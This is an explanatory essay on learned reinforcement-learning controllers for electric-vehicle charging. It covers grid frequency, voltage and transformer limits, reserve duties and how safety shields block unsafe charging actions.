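# Grid limits and safety shields for learned control of electric vehicle charging

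## What does a learned charging controller decide, and what could it harm?

Smart charging controls when and how fast electric vehicles take power from the grid. Without it, each car draws as much power as its charger allows from the moment it is plugged in until the battery is full. Most cars stay parked for much longer than that, so an operator can slow or delay their charging. A car with a bidirectional charger can also discharge its battery into the grid, which is called vehicle-to-grid (V2G). A group of cars or chargers under common control is a fleet. The company in control is usually an aggregator, which buys electricity for the fleet and may sell the fleet's ability to change its consumption as a service to the grid.

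Coordination matters because electric cars are large loads that tend to charge at the same time. In *China leverages electric vehicles to stabilize the power grid* (People's Daily, 2026), Ouyang Minggao, a professor at Tsinghua University, gives the example of five million cars charging overnight at 10 kW each. They would draw 50 million kW, far beyond the peak capacity of most city grids. Operators mostly spread out such demand with hand-written rules or mathematical optimisation. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained charging controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The result is a learned controller, or policy, and nobody has specified in advance what it will do in each situation.

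### One control step

In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) simulated a district of 600 charging ports supplied through 122 substations. The operator has bought a day's electricity in advance and must keep the fleet's total power close to the purchased profile. At each step, the controller receives the time of day, the target power, the power the fleet drew in the previous step and the maximum power the connected cars could absorb. For each port, it receives the charger's status, the time since the driver plugged in and the energy delivered since then. For each transformer, it receives the limit in force, the lowest limit announced for the period ahead and the load from everything other than cars. It does not receive departure times or battery levels, because operators of public chargers rarely have them.

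The controller outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each port, the fraction of the permitted charging current. This study excludes V2G, which would add negative numbers for discharging.

A controller meant to save money also takes price as an input. The learned home controller in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) received the household load, the solar output, the charge levels of the house battery and the car, the day-ahead electricity price, the hour and the weekday. Every 15 minutes it set the power of the battery and the car charger.

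Several systems then carry out the decision. *D4.1 Report on different smart charging management structure for electric vehicles* (Van Kriekinge and Naghdizadegan Jahromi, 2025) describes the chain at Green Energy Park, a working site in Belgium. A cloud program plans the charging every 15 minutes and whenever a car arrives or leaves. It sends power setpoints to a controller on the site, which passes them to the chargers. The site controller also balances the chargers continuously to prevent overcurrent, because the cloud program cannot react within seconds to changes such as a sudden drop in solar output. If the link to the cloud fails, the site controller takes over and charges every car as fast as the grid connection allows.

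Drivers enter their departure time and energy need on a web page, or accept a default such as 40 kWh by the end of the working day. Each car limits the power it draws but does not report this limit to the charger, so the site controller measures it by briefly charging each new arrival at full power.

An outside company can also pay the site to shift its consumption. Three minutes before each quarter-hour, the cloud program calculates its plan without that payment. A minute later, the company sends a price for using more or less than planned, and the program plans again. The network operator, which runs the wires, affects these plans through its capacity tariff and the connection's maximum power. Charging on public streets involves more parties. According to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory, a pilot that Amsterdam began in March 2025 brought together a charge point operator, a charging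 platform, a mobility provider and the city. The planner at Green Energy Park is not learned. A learned policy would replace it, and the rest of the chain could stay as it is.

### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Reinforcement learning describes each step in terms of a state, an action and a reward. The state is everything about the cars and the grid that bears on what happens next, of which the controller may see only a part. The action is the set of charging powers, and the reward is a number that scores the outcome. A policy maps what the controller sees to an action, and today it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

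J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. Ruddick and colleagues used γ = 0.7 with quarter-hour steps, so a euro saved an hour from now counted for about a quarter of a euro saved immediately.

The designer chooses the reward, and the policy will serve that choice literally. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues score each step as

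r = −(min{P_set, P_pot} − P_tot)²,

where P_set is the purchased power, P_pot the most that the connected cars could absorb and P_tot what they actually draw. The best score is zero. Suppose a 42 kW transformer feeds houses drawing 20 kW and four cars that can each take 11 kW, and the operator has bought 44 kW. Charging all four cars at full power earns a perfect score and puts 64 kW through the transformer. For this reason the study treats transformer loading as a separate constraint. Many designers add penalties to the reward instead. The one in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) has a weight of 50 on unmet charging demand, 50 on user dissatisfaction and 5 on charging while the grid's carbon intensity is high. Such weights are judgements about what matters, and the policy inherits them.

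During training, the program tries actions with some randomness, records what follows, and adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely. This takes a lot of experience. Ruddick and colleagues cite an earlier simulated study in which a learned energy controller needed about 18.6 weeks of 15-minute steps to come within 5% of a conventional optimiser, and about two years to match it. On real chargers, some of an untrained controller's mistakes would overload equipment, so training happens mostly in simulators. These are getting faster, and *Chargax* (2025) runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier charging simulators.

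Model error is any difference between the grid as a controller represents it and the real grid. For example, EV2Gym, the simulator that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues used, counts the power that reaches the batteries as the load on the transformer. A real transformer also carries the charging losses, which add about 5% if the charger is 95% efficient. The team allowed for this by training against a tightened limit.

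### Why operators want it

The simplest alternative is a fixed rule, such as charging every car as fast as possible or letting the cars take turns (Round-Robin). Such rules are cheap to implement and easy to inspect, but these two don't account for transformer limits. In the 600-port simulation, Round-Robin overloaded transformers on 77% of days. Static or dynamic load balancing does respect a local limit, but it reacts only to current conditions and doesn't plan for cheap hours or later departures.

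Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the hours ahead, solves for the best charging schedule within explicit limits, applies the first step and then solves again. It needs a model of the site and at least a rough estimate of how much energy each car needs and when it will leave. The calculation also grows with the number of chargers. *Can A.I. Revolutionize EV Dispatch?*, a study from TU Delft's repository, likewise faults both written rules and mathematical programming for scaling poorly.

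A learned policy does its heavy computing before use, so each decision takes only one pass of the measurements through a network. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues dispatch all 600 ports in at most 2.3 milliseconds on one laptop processor thread, with a network that stays the same size whether it serves 20 ports or 600. The Green Energy Park optimiser needs up to a second for 100 cars that each stay eight hours, but that is ample for a plan that changes every 15 minutes. The extra speed matters for very large fleets and for services that must respond almost at once.

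The better argument for a learned controller is that it can work with missing information. Van Kriekinge and Naghdizadegan Jahromi report that drivers' inaccurate entries waste a large part of the flexibility that an optimiser could use. A policy trained on many charging sessions can act on what the charger measures, without drivers having to say when they will leave.

### What could go wrong

Transformers heat up under load, and sustained excess heat ages their insulation and shortens their lives. The hardware that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues model enforces the current limits of each port and station, but not that of the transformer upstream, so it will carry out a command that overloads the transformer if the command stays within the charger's own rating. A single overload may do no damage, and loading guides permit short, moderate ones, depending on how hot the transformer already is.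 But a policy that repeats the command every evening could shorten the transformer's life.

Cars charging on a long local line also lower the neighbours' voltage, most of all at the far end, and cars discharging raise it. If the voltage leaves the permitted range, appliances may malfunction and protective equipment may disconnect.

A learned charging controller can also harm the wider grid. An aggregator can sell reserve, a promise to change the fleet's power when the grid's frequency moves. If a power station fails when the batteries are empty or the cars have driven away, the fleet cannot deliver the promised power, and the frequency falls further than the grid's operators planned for.

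Finally, a controller can harm drivers, who may return to a car without enough charge to get home. Energy withheld to protect a transformer has to reach the car later or not at all, so protecting the grid can conflict with serving drivers. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues constrain the mean satisfaction of the fleet, but they warn that a good mean can hide badly served vehicles.

### Where things stand in 2026

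The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* counts more than 20 million electric cars sold in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. pv magazine Australia puts the fleet at nearly 80 million, excluding two- and three-wheelers, and on current policies it could reach 510 million by 2035. Even then, electric vehicles would add only about 4% to world electricity demand by the IEA's estimate, but they strain the grid because of where and when they charge.

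V2G is at a much earlier stage. The first commercial offers to private owners appeared in 2025, few models support it, and rules differ from place to place. In the United States, roughly 250,000 General Motors cars can charge in both directions (TechSpot, *GM just updated 250,000 EVs to sell power back to the grid*, 2026). Green (2026) reported in July that Eversource and National Grid would admit such cars to a programme that pays customers to shift demand (*Vehicle-to-grid added to Massachusetts utilities' ConnectedSolutions demand response VPP*). In September the Californian utility PG&E widened its scheme, with incentives of up to $17,000, as Lambert (2026) reported in *PG&E expands V2X program with Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and $17K incentives*. China expects 50 million kW of adjustable capacity from V2G by 2030, and Ouyang calls the next five years a launch phase.

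Software already manages the charging of real cars on a large scale, but most of the systems operators have described either don't use reinforcement learning or can't be identified as using it. *AI in Charge*, a field experiment on an AI-managed tariff, found that household demand in peak hours fell by 42% over more than a year, but "AI" can cover many methods. Southern Company, a US utility group, managed more than 200 electric trucks for six months with what T&D World's *Southern Company and Ford Pro Complete Managed Charging Pilot for EV Fleets* calls an energy management algorithm. Green Energy Park ran MPC for several months. The same project also trained a reinforcement learning policy, but tested it on Belgian market prices from 2023, not on the chargers.

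The closest thing to a field test of a learned controller is an experiment that Ruddick and colleagues ran from 11 April to 17 June 2024. They built four replicas of a household electrical installation with real batteries and solar panels, and used electric heaters to stand in for the appliances and the car. Four controllers rotated among the houses over 48 usable days. Costs under fixed rules, a decision tree and MPC were within 0.6% of one another. Costs under the reinforcement learning controller were 25.5% higher. It had only 12 days in each house and was still learning, so the figure gives a fair idea of the cost of learning on site, but not of what a mature policy would achieve. All four controllers sent their commands through a corrective layer, but the houses still exceeded their grid limit, by a total of 593.9 Wh under the learned controller, 408.4 Wh under the fixed rules and 27.1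 Wh under the decision tree.

Other examples are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2025) reviews more than fifty influential studies, most of which used only simulation; one exception tested bidirectional charging with real building and vehicle hardware. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists real deployments in gas turbines, building cooling and coal-fired power stations, but none in vehicle charging. A commercial operator may be running a learned policy without disclosing it, but the public evidence on how such policies affect the grid comes almost entirely from simulators.

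A grid limit is a stated bound on frequency, voltage or equipment loading, or a stated duty to respond when one of them changes. A shield is a component outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action against a model and a safety specification, and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Engineers wrote grid limits long before anyone trained a policy to charge cars, and the question is whether those limits can serve as a shield.

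## Which frequency, voltage and loading limits bind a fleet of electric vehicles?

The limits on a fleet of electric vehicles are spread over product standards, grid codes, reserve contracts and connection agreements. Most of them apply to one charger, one connection point or the network itself, and most don't mention fleets, so an aggregator has to work out which requirements its fleet must meet. The European Commission's *Establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft of new EU connection rules, is typical in treating a car park with a hundred 22 kW bidirectional chargers as a hundred small devices rather than a 2.2 MW power station.

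### Frequency and the balance of power

A grid must generate power at the same rate as its customers consume it. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning rotors in power stations supply the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls.

How fast it falls follows from the energy of a rotating mass, E = ½Jω², where J is the moment of inertia and ω the speed of rotation. This energy changes at the rate of the imbalance ΔP, so Jω·dω/dt = ΔP. Replacing J with 2E/ω² and speed with frequency gives the swing equation:

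df/dt = f₀·ΔP/(2E)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, t is the time in seconds, and f₀ is the nominal frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. ΔP is production minus consumption in megawatts, and E is the kinetic energy of all the synchronised machines at nominal speed, in megawatt-seconds. The equation describes the first moments after a disturbance, before any controller reacts.

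Suppose a continental grid holds 1,500,000 MW·s of kinetic energy and loses 3,000 MW of production, the size of incident for which Continental Europe keeps its fastest reserve. The frequency falls by 0.05 Hz per second and reaches 49.8 Hz after four seconds. An island grid with 25,000 MW·s that loses 500 MW reaches 49.8 Hz in 0.4 seconds. About 270,000 cars starting to charge at 11 kW together would cause the same ΔP as the 3,000 MW loss.

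All devices on a synchronised grid share one frequency, and no fleet can keep it steady alone. Frequency rules therefore specify how each device must respond when the frequency changes.

### Droop and reserve

The usual reaction is droop, a fixed rule that changes power in proportion to the deviation. The European Commission defines it as the relative change in frequency divided by the relative change in power. Turned round, the definition gives the required response:

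R = −P_ref·Δf/(s·f₀)

R is the extra power a device must give the grid, by discharging more or charging less. P_ref is the device's reference power, and s is the droop, with a smaller s giving a stronger response. Δf is the frequency's deviation from its nominal value, or from the edge of a band in which the device need not react.

Aggregators meet a steep version of this rule when they sell frequency containment reserve. ACER's *High energy bills and fixed contracts continue to prevail*, from the EU agency of energy regulators, describes this reserve as the first line of automatic response, active within seconds. The EU's System Operation Guideline of 2017 fixes the terms for Continental Europe. Providers must deliver everything they have sold when the frequency is 200 mHz from nominal, and proportionally less for smaller deviations. A fleet that has sold 1 MW must therefore supply

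R = 1 MW × (0.1 Hz/0.2 Hz) = 0.5 MW

at 49.9 Hz. In the terms of the general formula its droop is 0.4%, because 0.2 Hz is 0.4% of 50 Hz. After a jump of 200 mHz or more, half of the reserve must arrive within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. Measurement insensitivity and any deliberate dead zone may together hide no more than 10 mHz.

The reserve is symmetrical, so the same fleet must absorb an extra 0.5 MW at 50.1 Hz. With 11 kW chargers and V2G, about 91 idle cars can provide 1 MW in either direction. Without V2G, the aggregator needs about 182 cars, all charging at half power, so that it can raise them to full power or cut them to zero.

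The cars also need enough stored energy to discharge or enough spare battery capacity to charge. For providers with limited energy storage, the guideline sets a minimum time, between 15 and 30 minutes, for which they must sustain a full response once the grid enters its alert state. ACER became responsible for setting the exact figure. At 15 minutes, 1 MW of reserve requires 0.25 MWh in each direction, or about 2.7 kWh for each of the 91 cars. If 30 cars leave and the aggregator does not replace them, the rest can deliver only 0.67 MW. This shortfall does not push any charger past its rating, and it will go unnoticed until the grid frequency changes.

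### Staying connected and disconnecting

Selling reserve is voluntary, but a device that can feed power into the grid must meet certain requirements to connect. The most basic is ride-through, which means staying connected during a disturbance. If thousands of small devices switched off at the first dip in voltage or frequency, they would make the disturbance worse. But a device must also trip, or disconnect automatically, when conditions are bad enough to endanger equipment or people repairing a line.

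In the United States, the voltage and frequency limits come from IEEE 1547, a standard for small generators and batteries on local grids. The 2018 edition, amended in 2020, becomes binding when a state regulator or a utility adopts it. It applies to a bidirectional charger that runs in parallel with the grid, but not to a one-way charger, which it treats as ordinary load. The standard has three ride-through categories, and Category III is the most demanding.

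Voltages here are in per unit (p.u.), fractions of the nominal value. Under the Category III defaults, a device at 0.80 p.u. must keep operating for 20 seconds and disconnect, or trip, by 21 seconds. It must also trip after 13 seconds above 1.10 p.u., after 2 seconds below 0.50 p.u. and within 0.16 seconds above 1.20 p.u. The default frequency limits require it to trip after 300 seconds below 58.5 Hz or above 61.2 Hz, and after 0.16 seconds below 56.5 Hz or above 62.0 Hz. Utilities can change these settings within stated ranges.

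The European draft has a separate article for V2G cars and chargers of up to 50 kW. It lists the conditions they must survive but gives no thresholds at which they must trip.

| | IEEE 1547, Category III defaults | European Commission draft, V2G up to 50 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage for continuous operation | 0.88–1.10 p.u. | 0.85–1.10 p.u. |
| Deep voltage dip | Below 0.50 p.u.: stay connected for 1 s, exchanging no power | Down to 0.05 p.u. for 0.15 s, with voltage then recovering to 0.85 p.u. by 3 s |
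| Frequency for continuous operation | 58.8–61.2 Hz | 49.0–51.0 Hz |
| Frequency for limited periods | 57.0–58.8 and 61.2–61.8 Hz: 299 s | 47.5–49.0 and 51.0–51.5 Hz: 30 min; 51.5–52.5 Hz: 10 s |
| Rate of change of frequency to withstand | 3 Hz/s | 4 Hz/s over 0.25 s, falling to 1.25 Hz/s over 2 s |
| Frequency droop | 5%, beyond 36 mHz from nominal | 5%, beyond 200 mHz in most of the EU |
| Speed of droop response | 5 s | 0.5 s for a 30% change, 1.2 s for a 90% change |

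After a fault clears, a European V2G car must return to its pre-fault power within a second. If it has tripped, it may reconnect automatically only after voltage has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 p.u. and frequency between 49.8 and 50.1 Hz for 60 seconds.

The 5% droop requires a much smaller response than the reserve rule. If a car in Germany is charging at 11 kW when the frequency drops through 49.8 Hz, it must reduce its charging by 0.3/(0.05 × 50), or 12% (1.3 kW), at 49.5 Hz. By 49.0 Hz, where relays in Continental Europe start to cut off customers, it must have cut its charging by about a third. The European Commission is stricter with stationary batteries, whose default droop for low frequency is 1%. P_ref for a car is its actual power when the frequency crosses the threshold, so a car that is plugged in but idle does not have to respond.

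The draft requires a V2G car to hold its power steady as the frequency varies between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, the band in which paid reserve operates. Outside that band, the droop response takes priority over any setpoint that would move the car's power in the wrong direction. If a learned controller kept sending a full-charging setpoint at 49.5 Hz, a compliant car would not follow it.

The required speed determines where the response can run. A policy that sends commands through a cloud service every 15 minutes is too slow, and even the link between charger and car may be. *Automotive industry views on NC DC*, from the European carmakers' association ACEA, covers related rules for one-way charging. In a companion presentation, ACEA estimated that a charger directing an AC-connected V2G car could respond in about 1.5 seconds. That meets the two-second limit in the older rules but not a half-second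 limit, so ACEA concluded that the function belongs in the car's onboard charger.

Remote commands have looser timing. The charger must follow an instruction "without undue delay". *The EU's new grid code puts bidirectional chargers in a class* (2026), by the charging software company Plugchoice, reports that the draft's test procedures allow between 4 and 55 seconds to process a setpoint. The Commission's text applies the half-second limit to the frequency response, although Plugchoice's later *The EU grid code consultation closed with 117 responses* (2026) applies it to remote instructions.

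### Is the European revision in force?

The European Commission does not appear to have adopted NC RfG 2.0 as of early December 2026, since there is no public report of adoption. It published the draft on 8 July 2026 and took comments until 25 August. Plugchoice found 117 responses on the Commission's register, with adoption planned for the fourth quarter. Giner Folqués, in *ENTSO-E’s Ongoing Guidance Document on National Implementation of NC RfG 2.0*, expected entry into force around the end of the year. The act needs no vote by member states, though the European Parliament and the Council can object to it.

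The exact date matters little for fleets. The V2G articles apply to new types of car and charger three years after entry into force, and to all new cars and chargers after four years. Plugchoice expects these dates to fall in late 2029 and late 2030 if the Commission keeps to its plan. The requirements cover only a new car paired with a new charger, so every V2G car on European roads today is exempt.

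Until then, the older code, the European Commission's *Establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2016), remains in force. It contains no provisions for electric vehicles. Plugchoice places a bidirectional home charger in the code's lightest class, Type A, but the code excludes storage devices other than pumped hydro, and a car battery is a storage device. In practice, national rules apply instead, and they differ. Giner (2026), in *ENTSO-E Updates*, reported that ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, had advised its members in December 2025 to start revising national requirements without waiting for the EU.

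Rules for one-way chargers, which make up nearly all chargers, will take longer. These chargers come under a separate code for electricity demand, and the Commission planned to finish the generator code first, according to minutes of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee. The duties ACEA listed from a draft of the demand code resemble those for V2G: reducing charging when frequency is low, withstanding fast changes of frequency and riding through faults. If these duties become law, cars that only charge will have to help the grid in an emergency, which no EU connection code now requires of them.

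### Voltage along a street

Frequency is the same across a synchronised grid, but voltage differs from house to house. Current flowing along a street's supply line, or feeder, loses voltage to the cable's resistance. For a three-phase line the relative drop is approximately

ΔV/V ≈ (R_c·P + X·Q)/V²

where R_c is the cable's resistance and X its reactance, both in ohms, V is the voltage between phases, P is the power flowing towards the customer and Q is the reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and a device without doing useful work, but it affects voltage. In street cables resistance usually outweighs reactance, so P matters most.

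Suppose six cars charge at 11 kW each at the far end of 300 metres of common aluminium cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. At 400 volts, the voltage drop is 0.1 × 66,000/160,000, or about 4%. If evening cooking and heating have already lowered the voltage at the end of the street to 0.95 p.u., the cars lower it to 0.91. When the same six cars discharge, the power flow reverses and the voltage rises by about 4%. On a sunny afternoon with solar panels exporting, that could raise the voltage from 1.05 to 1.09 p.u. Both voltages are just within European limits, but a seventh or eighth car might push them outside.

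A bidirectional charger can offset part of this by supplying or absorbing reactive power, and the European Commission wants V2G equipment to do so automatically. IEEE 1547 also includes a voltage droop that lowers a device's output as voltage rises from 1.06 to 1.10 p.u., but it stays off unless the utility asks for it.

EN 50160, the European standard for supply voltage, sets statistical limits on the mean voltage over each ten-minute interval. In each week, 95% of these means must lie within 10% of nominal, and all of them must lie between 15% below and 10% above it. A street can therefore spend more than eight hours a week between 85% and 90% of nominal and still comply. A dip of a few seconds barely changes a ten-minute mean. A controller could exploit these rules by timing its charging around the averaging intervals.

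EN 50160 also limits frequency, measured as ten-second averages. On a synchronised grid, these averages must stay within 1% of 50 Hz for 99.5% of the year and between 47 and 52 Hz at all times.

The American voltage standard, ANSI C84.1, has two ranges. A house with a nominal 120-volt supply should normally receive between 114 and 126 volts (±5%). A wider range of 110 to 127 volts is acceptable for short, infrequent excursions, which the utility is expected to correct within a reasonable time. Both ranges apply to sustained voltage, and neither uses a weekly percentile as the European standard does.

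EN 50160 and ANSI C84.1 apply to the company that supplies the power. If six charging cars pull the voltage on a street below 0.85 p.u., the network operator has failed to meet EN 50160. The drivers and their aggregator have broken a voltage rule only if the connection agreement contains one.

### Transformers and cables

A transformer's rating limits how hot it gets, and the heat produced in its windings grows with the square of the current. The small transformer from the previous section, rated for 42 kW and carrying 64 kW, runs at 1.5 times its rated current, so its windings produce 2.3 times as much heat as they would at that rating. The windings warm up within minutes, but the oil around them takes hours, so an overload that starts with cool oil can end before anything gets too hot.

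By the rule of thumb in the international loading guide, IEC 60076-7, a transformer's ordinary paper insulation ages at its normal rate when the hottest point of the winding is at 98 °C, and twice as fast for every 6 °C above that. An hour at 110 °C therefore uses up four hours of insulation life. A night at 80 °C offsets some of that loss, because the insulation then ages at an eighth of the normal rate. The guide's limits for distribution transformers are 1.5 times rated current in a normal daily cycle and twice rated current in a short emergency, provided temperatures stay within stated bounds.

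Most charging studies set the transformer's limit at 100% of its rated power. This is a sensible convention, because a controller seldom knows the temperature of the transformer's oil. But a simulator that counts each overload as one violation treats 105% for ten minutes on a January evening the same as 150% for five hours in a heatwave.

Fuses and circuit breakers tolerate less overload, though their response also depends on heat and time. A standard European fuse carries 1.25 times its rated current for at least an hour and blows within an hour or two at 1.6 times. A short circuit melts it in milliseconds. The charger's own electronics set the firmest loading limit by capping the current.

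### Three logical forms

These rules take three forms when written as conditions on a controller. Some are bounds on a grid quantity, such as 0.90 ≤ V ≤ 1.10 for the voltage at a given house. Whether the bound holds depends on the fleet, the neighbours, the weather and the state of the network. A controller can therefore violate the bound without changing its behaviour, and cannot always bring the quantity back within it. The controller needs a model of the grid to predict whether an action will keep the quantity within the bound.

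Other limits cap the power of one device or connection, |P| ≤ P_max. These include charger ratings, connection capacities and operating envelopes, which are time-varying caps that some network operators send to customers. The fleet can measure and control this power. Where a cap covers a whole site, the household load also counts towards it, but the cars can at least stop charging.

The remaining form of limit requires a response. If the frequency is f, the power must change by R(f) within a set time. Droop and reserve requirements have this form, and ride-through is similar because it requires a device to keep operating when conditions worsen.

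A controller can always stay within a cap by doing less. If it never charges a car, it will never overload a transformer. But doing less can breach a duty to respond. A fleet that has sold 1 MW of response must change its power by 0.5 MW at 49.9 Hz, so if it holds its power constant, it falls 0.5 MW short. Switching everything off can also fail. If the fleet was charging at 0.2 MW, switching off supplies only 0.2 MW and leaves it 0.3 MW short. If it was discharging, switching off moves its power in the wrong direction. Under a ride-through rule, disconnecting is a breach in its own right.

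The duty also reaches back in time. A fleet can respond at six o'clock only if it kept enough cars, spare charger capacity and stored energy at five. Let P be the fleet's discharging power, negative when it charges, and P_ch and P_dis the most it can charge and discharge. To sell a symmetrical reserve of R_max, it needs

−P_ch + R_max ≤ P ≤ P_dis − R_max

at every moment, and enough energy and empty battery space to sustain R_max for the minimum period. These are ordinary bounds, and a controller can check them before anything happens. They make the response possible, but something still has to carry it out when the frequency moves.

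The duty to support frequency can also conflict with voltage limits. Low frequency calls for discharging, but on a street already at 1.09 p.u. this may push the voltage over its limit. For larger power stations, the European Commission sets an order of priority: protection of the network and equipment, then any artificial inertia, then frequency control, and finally restrictions on power. The article on small V2G chargers has no such list. It gives frequency response priority over other power setpoints but includes no rule for when that response conflicts with the local voltage limit.

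### What follows a breach

| Limit | Form | Time over which it holds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger current rating | Cap on power | Instantaneous | The hardware refuses the command |
| Fuse or breaker | Cap on power | Milliseconds to hours, depending on the current | Disconnection |
| Contracted connection capacity | Cap on power | Set by contract, often 15-minute means | Extra charges, curtailment, eventually loss of the connection |
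| Transformer rating | Bound on a grid quantity | Minutes to hours, ageing over years | Shorter life, curtailment, in extreme cases failure |
| EN 50160 voltage | Bound on a grid quantity | Ten-minute means over a week | The network operator must fix it, by curtailing or reinforcing |
| IEEE 1547 trip settings | Duty to disconnect | 0.16 to 300 s | The device's own protection acts |
| Ride-through and connection droop | Duty to respond | Fractions of a second to 30 minutes | Failed certification, refusal of connection |
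| Containment reserve | Duty to respond | 15 to 30 s, sustained for at least 15 minutes | Lost payment, penalties, exclusion from the market |

Connection rules are enforced mainly before a device operates. Under the draft code, a network operator must refuse to connect equipment that does not comply and has no exemption, and a laboratory will have tested a sample of the car and charger beforehand. Once the equipment is connected, nobody checks how each charger responds to each disturbance. Reserve providers are checked more closely because the transmission operator tests them before they may sell reserves and can compare what they deliver with the measured frequency.

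Very few of these limits are absolute, meaning that no payment, percentile or grace period relaxes them. Those that are include the power balance, the current limits of power electronics and batteries, and protection against short circuits. No contract can supply missing energy, so if reserves fail and the frequency falls to 49.0 Hz, relays disconnect customers in stages to restore the balance. The European Commission recognises that, for V2G chargers above 50 kW, electrical protection against damage takes precedence over every other requirement in the code. Engineers can choose trip settings, but a controller must then treat them as fixed.

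Transformer loading and street voltage, the limits a charging policy is most likely to reach, are softer than any of these. A fleet can exceed them for a time, but the network operator and the neighbours bear the consequences, often years later. An aggregator that fails to deliver reserve loses money, but a single fleet's failure seldom has a visible effect on the frequency of a continental grid, and only a large shortfall across many providers would trigger the relays.

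## What does a shield do that a limit does not?

A limit specifies which situations are acceptable, while a shield checks whether each action is acceptable before the chargers carry it out. A shield may have to reject an action that breaks no limit immediately, because the action would make a breach unavoidable a few hours later.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard method for constructing a shield. Its worked example is simple enough to follow from start to finish and uses a hot water tank, which behaves much like a battery.

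### Building a shield

The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. A learned controller operates the valve to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) therefore rules out overflow, and

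G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. The method accepts only safety specifications, in which any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The car is full by 07:00" qualifies. "The car is eventually full" does not, because no finite wait proves it false.

The designer then supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. It can omit many details (the tank's abstraction leaves out heating), but it must be conservative, meaning that anything the real tank can do is also possible in the model.

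A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between two players. On each turn, the environment player picks an observation that the abstraction permits, such as a new water level, and the system player picks an action. The system player loses if the game reaches a state that violates the specification. The game for the tank has 602 states.

To solve the game, the program starts with all the states that satisfy the specification. It deletes any state where the environment player has a move that leaves the system player no way to stay among the remaining states. Each deletion can make other states fail this test, so the program repeats it until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system player can stay safe forever, whatever the environment player does.

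In each state, the shield permits every action that leads to the winning region and blocks all others. In the tank example, it stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still well within its limit, but once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. If 6 litres flow in during that time and none flow out, the level reaches 100 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield sits before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool that does this by masking out unsafe actions at every training step. A post-posed shield sits after the learner, passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. An operator can add it to a trained policy without retraining.

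With a post-posed shield, the designer also has to decide how to reward the learner when the shield rejects an action. The program can penalise the rejected action or give it the same reward as the replacement, in which case the learner has no reason to avoid it. Neither choice guarantees a policy that is safe without the shield, so an operator who trains with one should expect to keep it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the game Snake. In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely after it was removed than policies trained without one, even when blocked actions had been penalised.

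Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield prevented every violation without changing the score, and in the tank the shielded learners found the best policy sooner. Most of the shields took two seconds or less to compute.

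These were small simulated worlds, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact. The results confirm that the construction works when the model is right, which the proofs already implied. The main drawback Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They argue that no method can avoid this if safety depends on the state of the environment. In their game, the system player also wins whenever the environment behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real environment does so. For a charging fleet, the abstraction would have to bound how fast household demand can rise and how early a driver might leave.

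### The safe action set

The same idea can be written without a game. Let x be the state of the cars and the grid, and u an action. Let d be everything the controller cannot influence, such as household demand, and D the set of values of d that the designer considers possible. The next state is f(x, u, d). Let X be the set of states within every limit, and U(x) the set of actions that break no limit immediately.

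Now let S be the largest set of states inside X with this property: for every x in S, some action u in U(x) keeps f(x, u, d) in S for every d in D. The safe action set is

A(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : f(x, u, d) ∈ S for every d ∈ D}.

A limit check tests only whether the next state is in X, while the shield tests whether it is in S, the set of states from which a safe continuation exists. S is the winning region in different notation, and control engineers call such a set control invariant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of safety on this distinction, because a state can satisfy every constraint and still lead inevitably to a violation.

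Suppose ten cars with 11 kW chargers each need 22 kWh by 07:00, and the transformer that supplies them has 44 kW to spare all night. Together the cars need 220 kWh, which takes five hours at 44 kW, so charging must start by 02:00. A controller that waits until 03:00 for cheaper electricity has not yet broken any limit, because it has not overloaded the transformer and no driver has left with too little charge. But at 44 kW, it can deliver only 176 kWh in the remaining four hours. It must either average 55 kW, which overloads the transformer, or leave 44 kWh undelivered.

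If E is the energy still to deliver and t the hour, the state is safe when E ≤ 44(7 − t). Charging at a total power P for the next quarter of an hour reduces E by P/4, so P is safe if

E − P/4 ≤ 44(6.75 − t).

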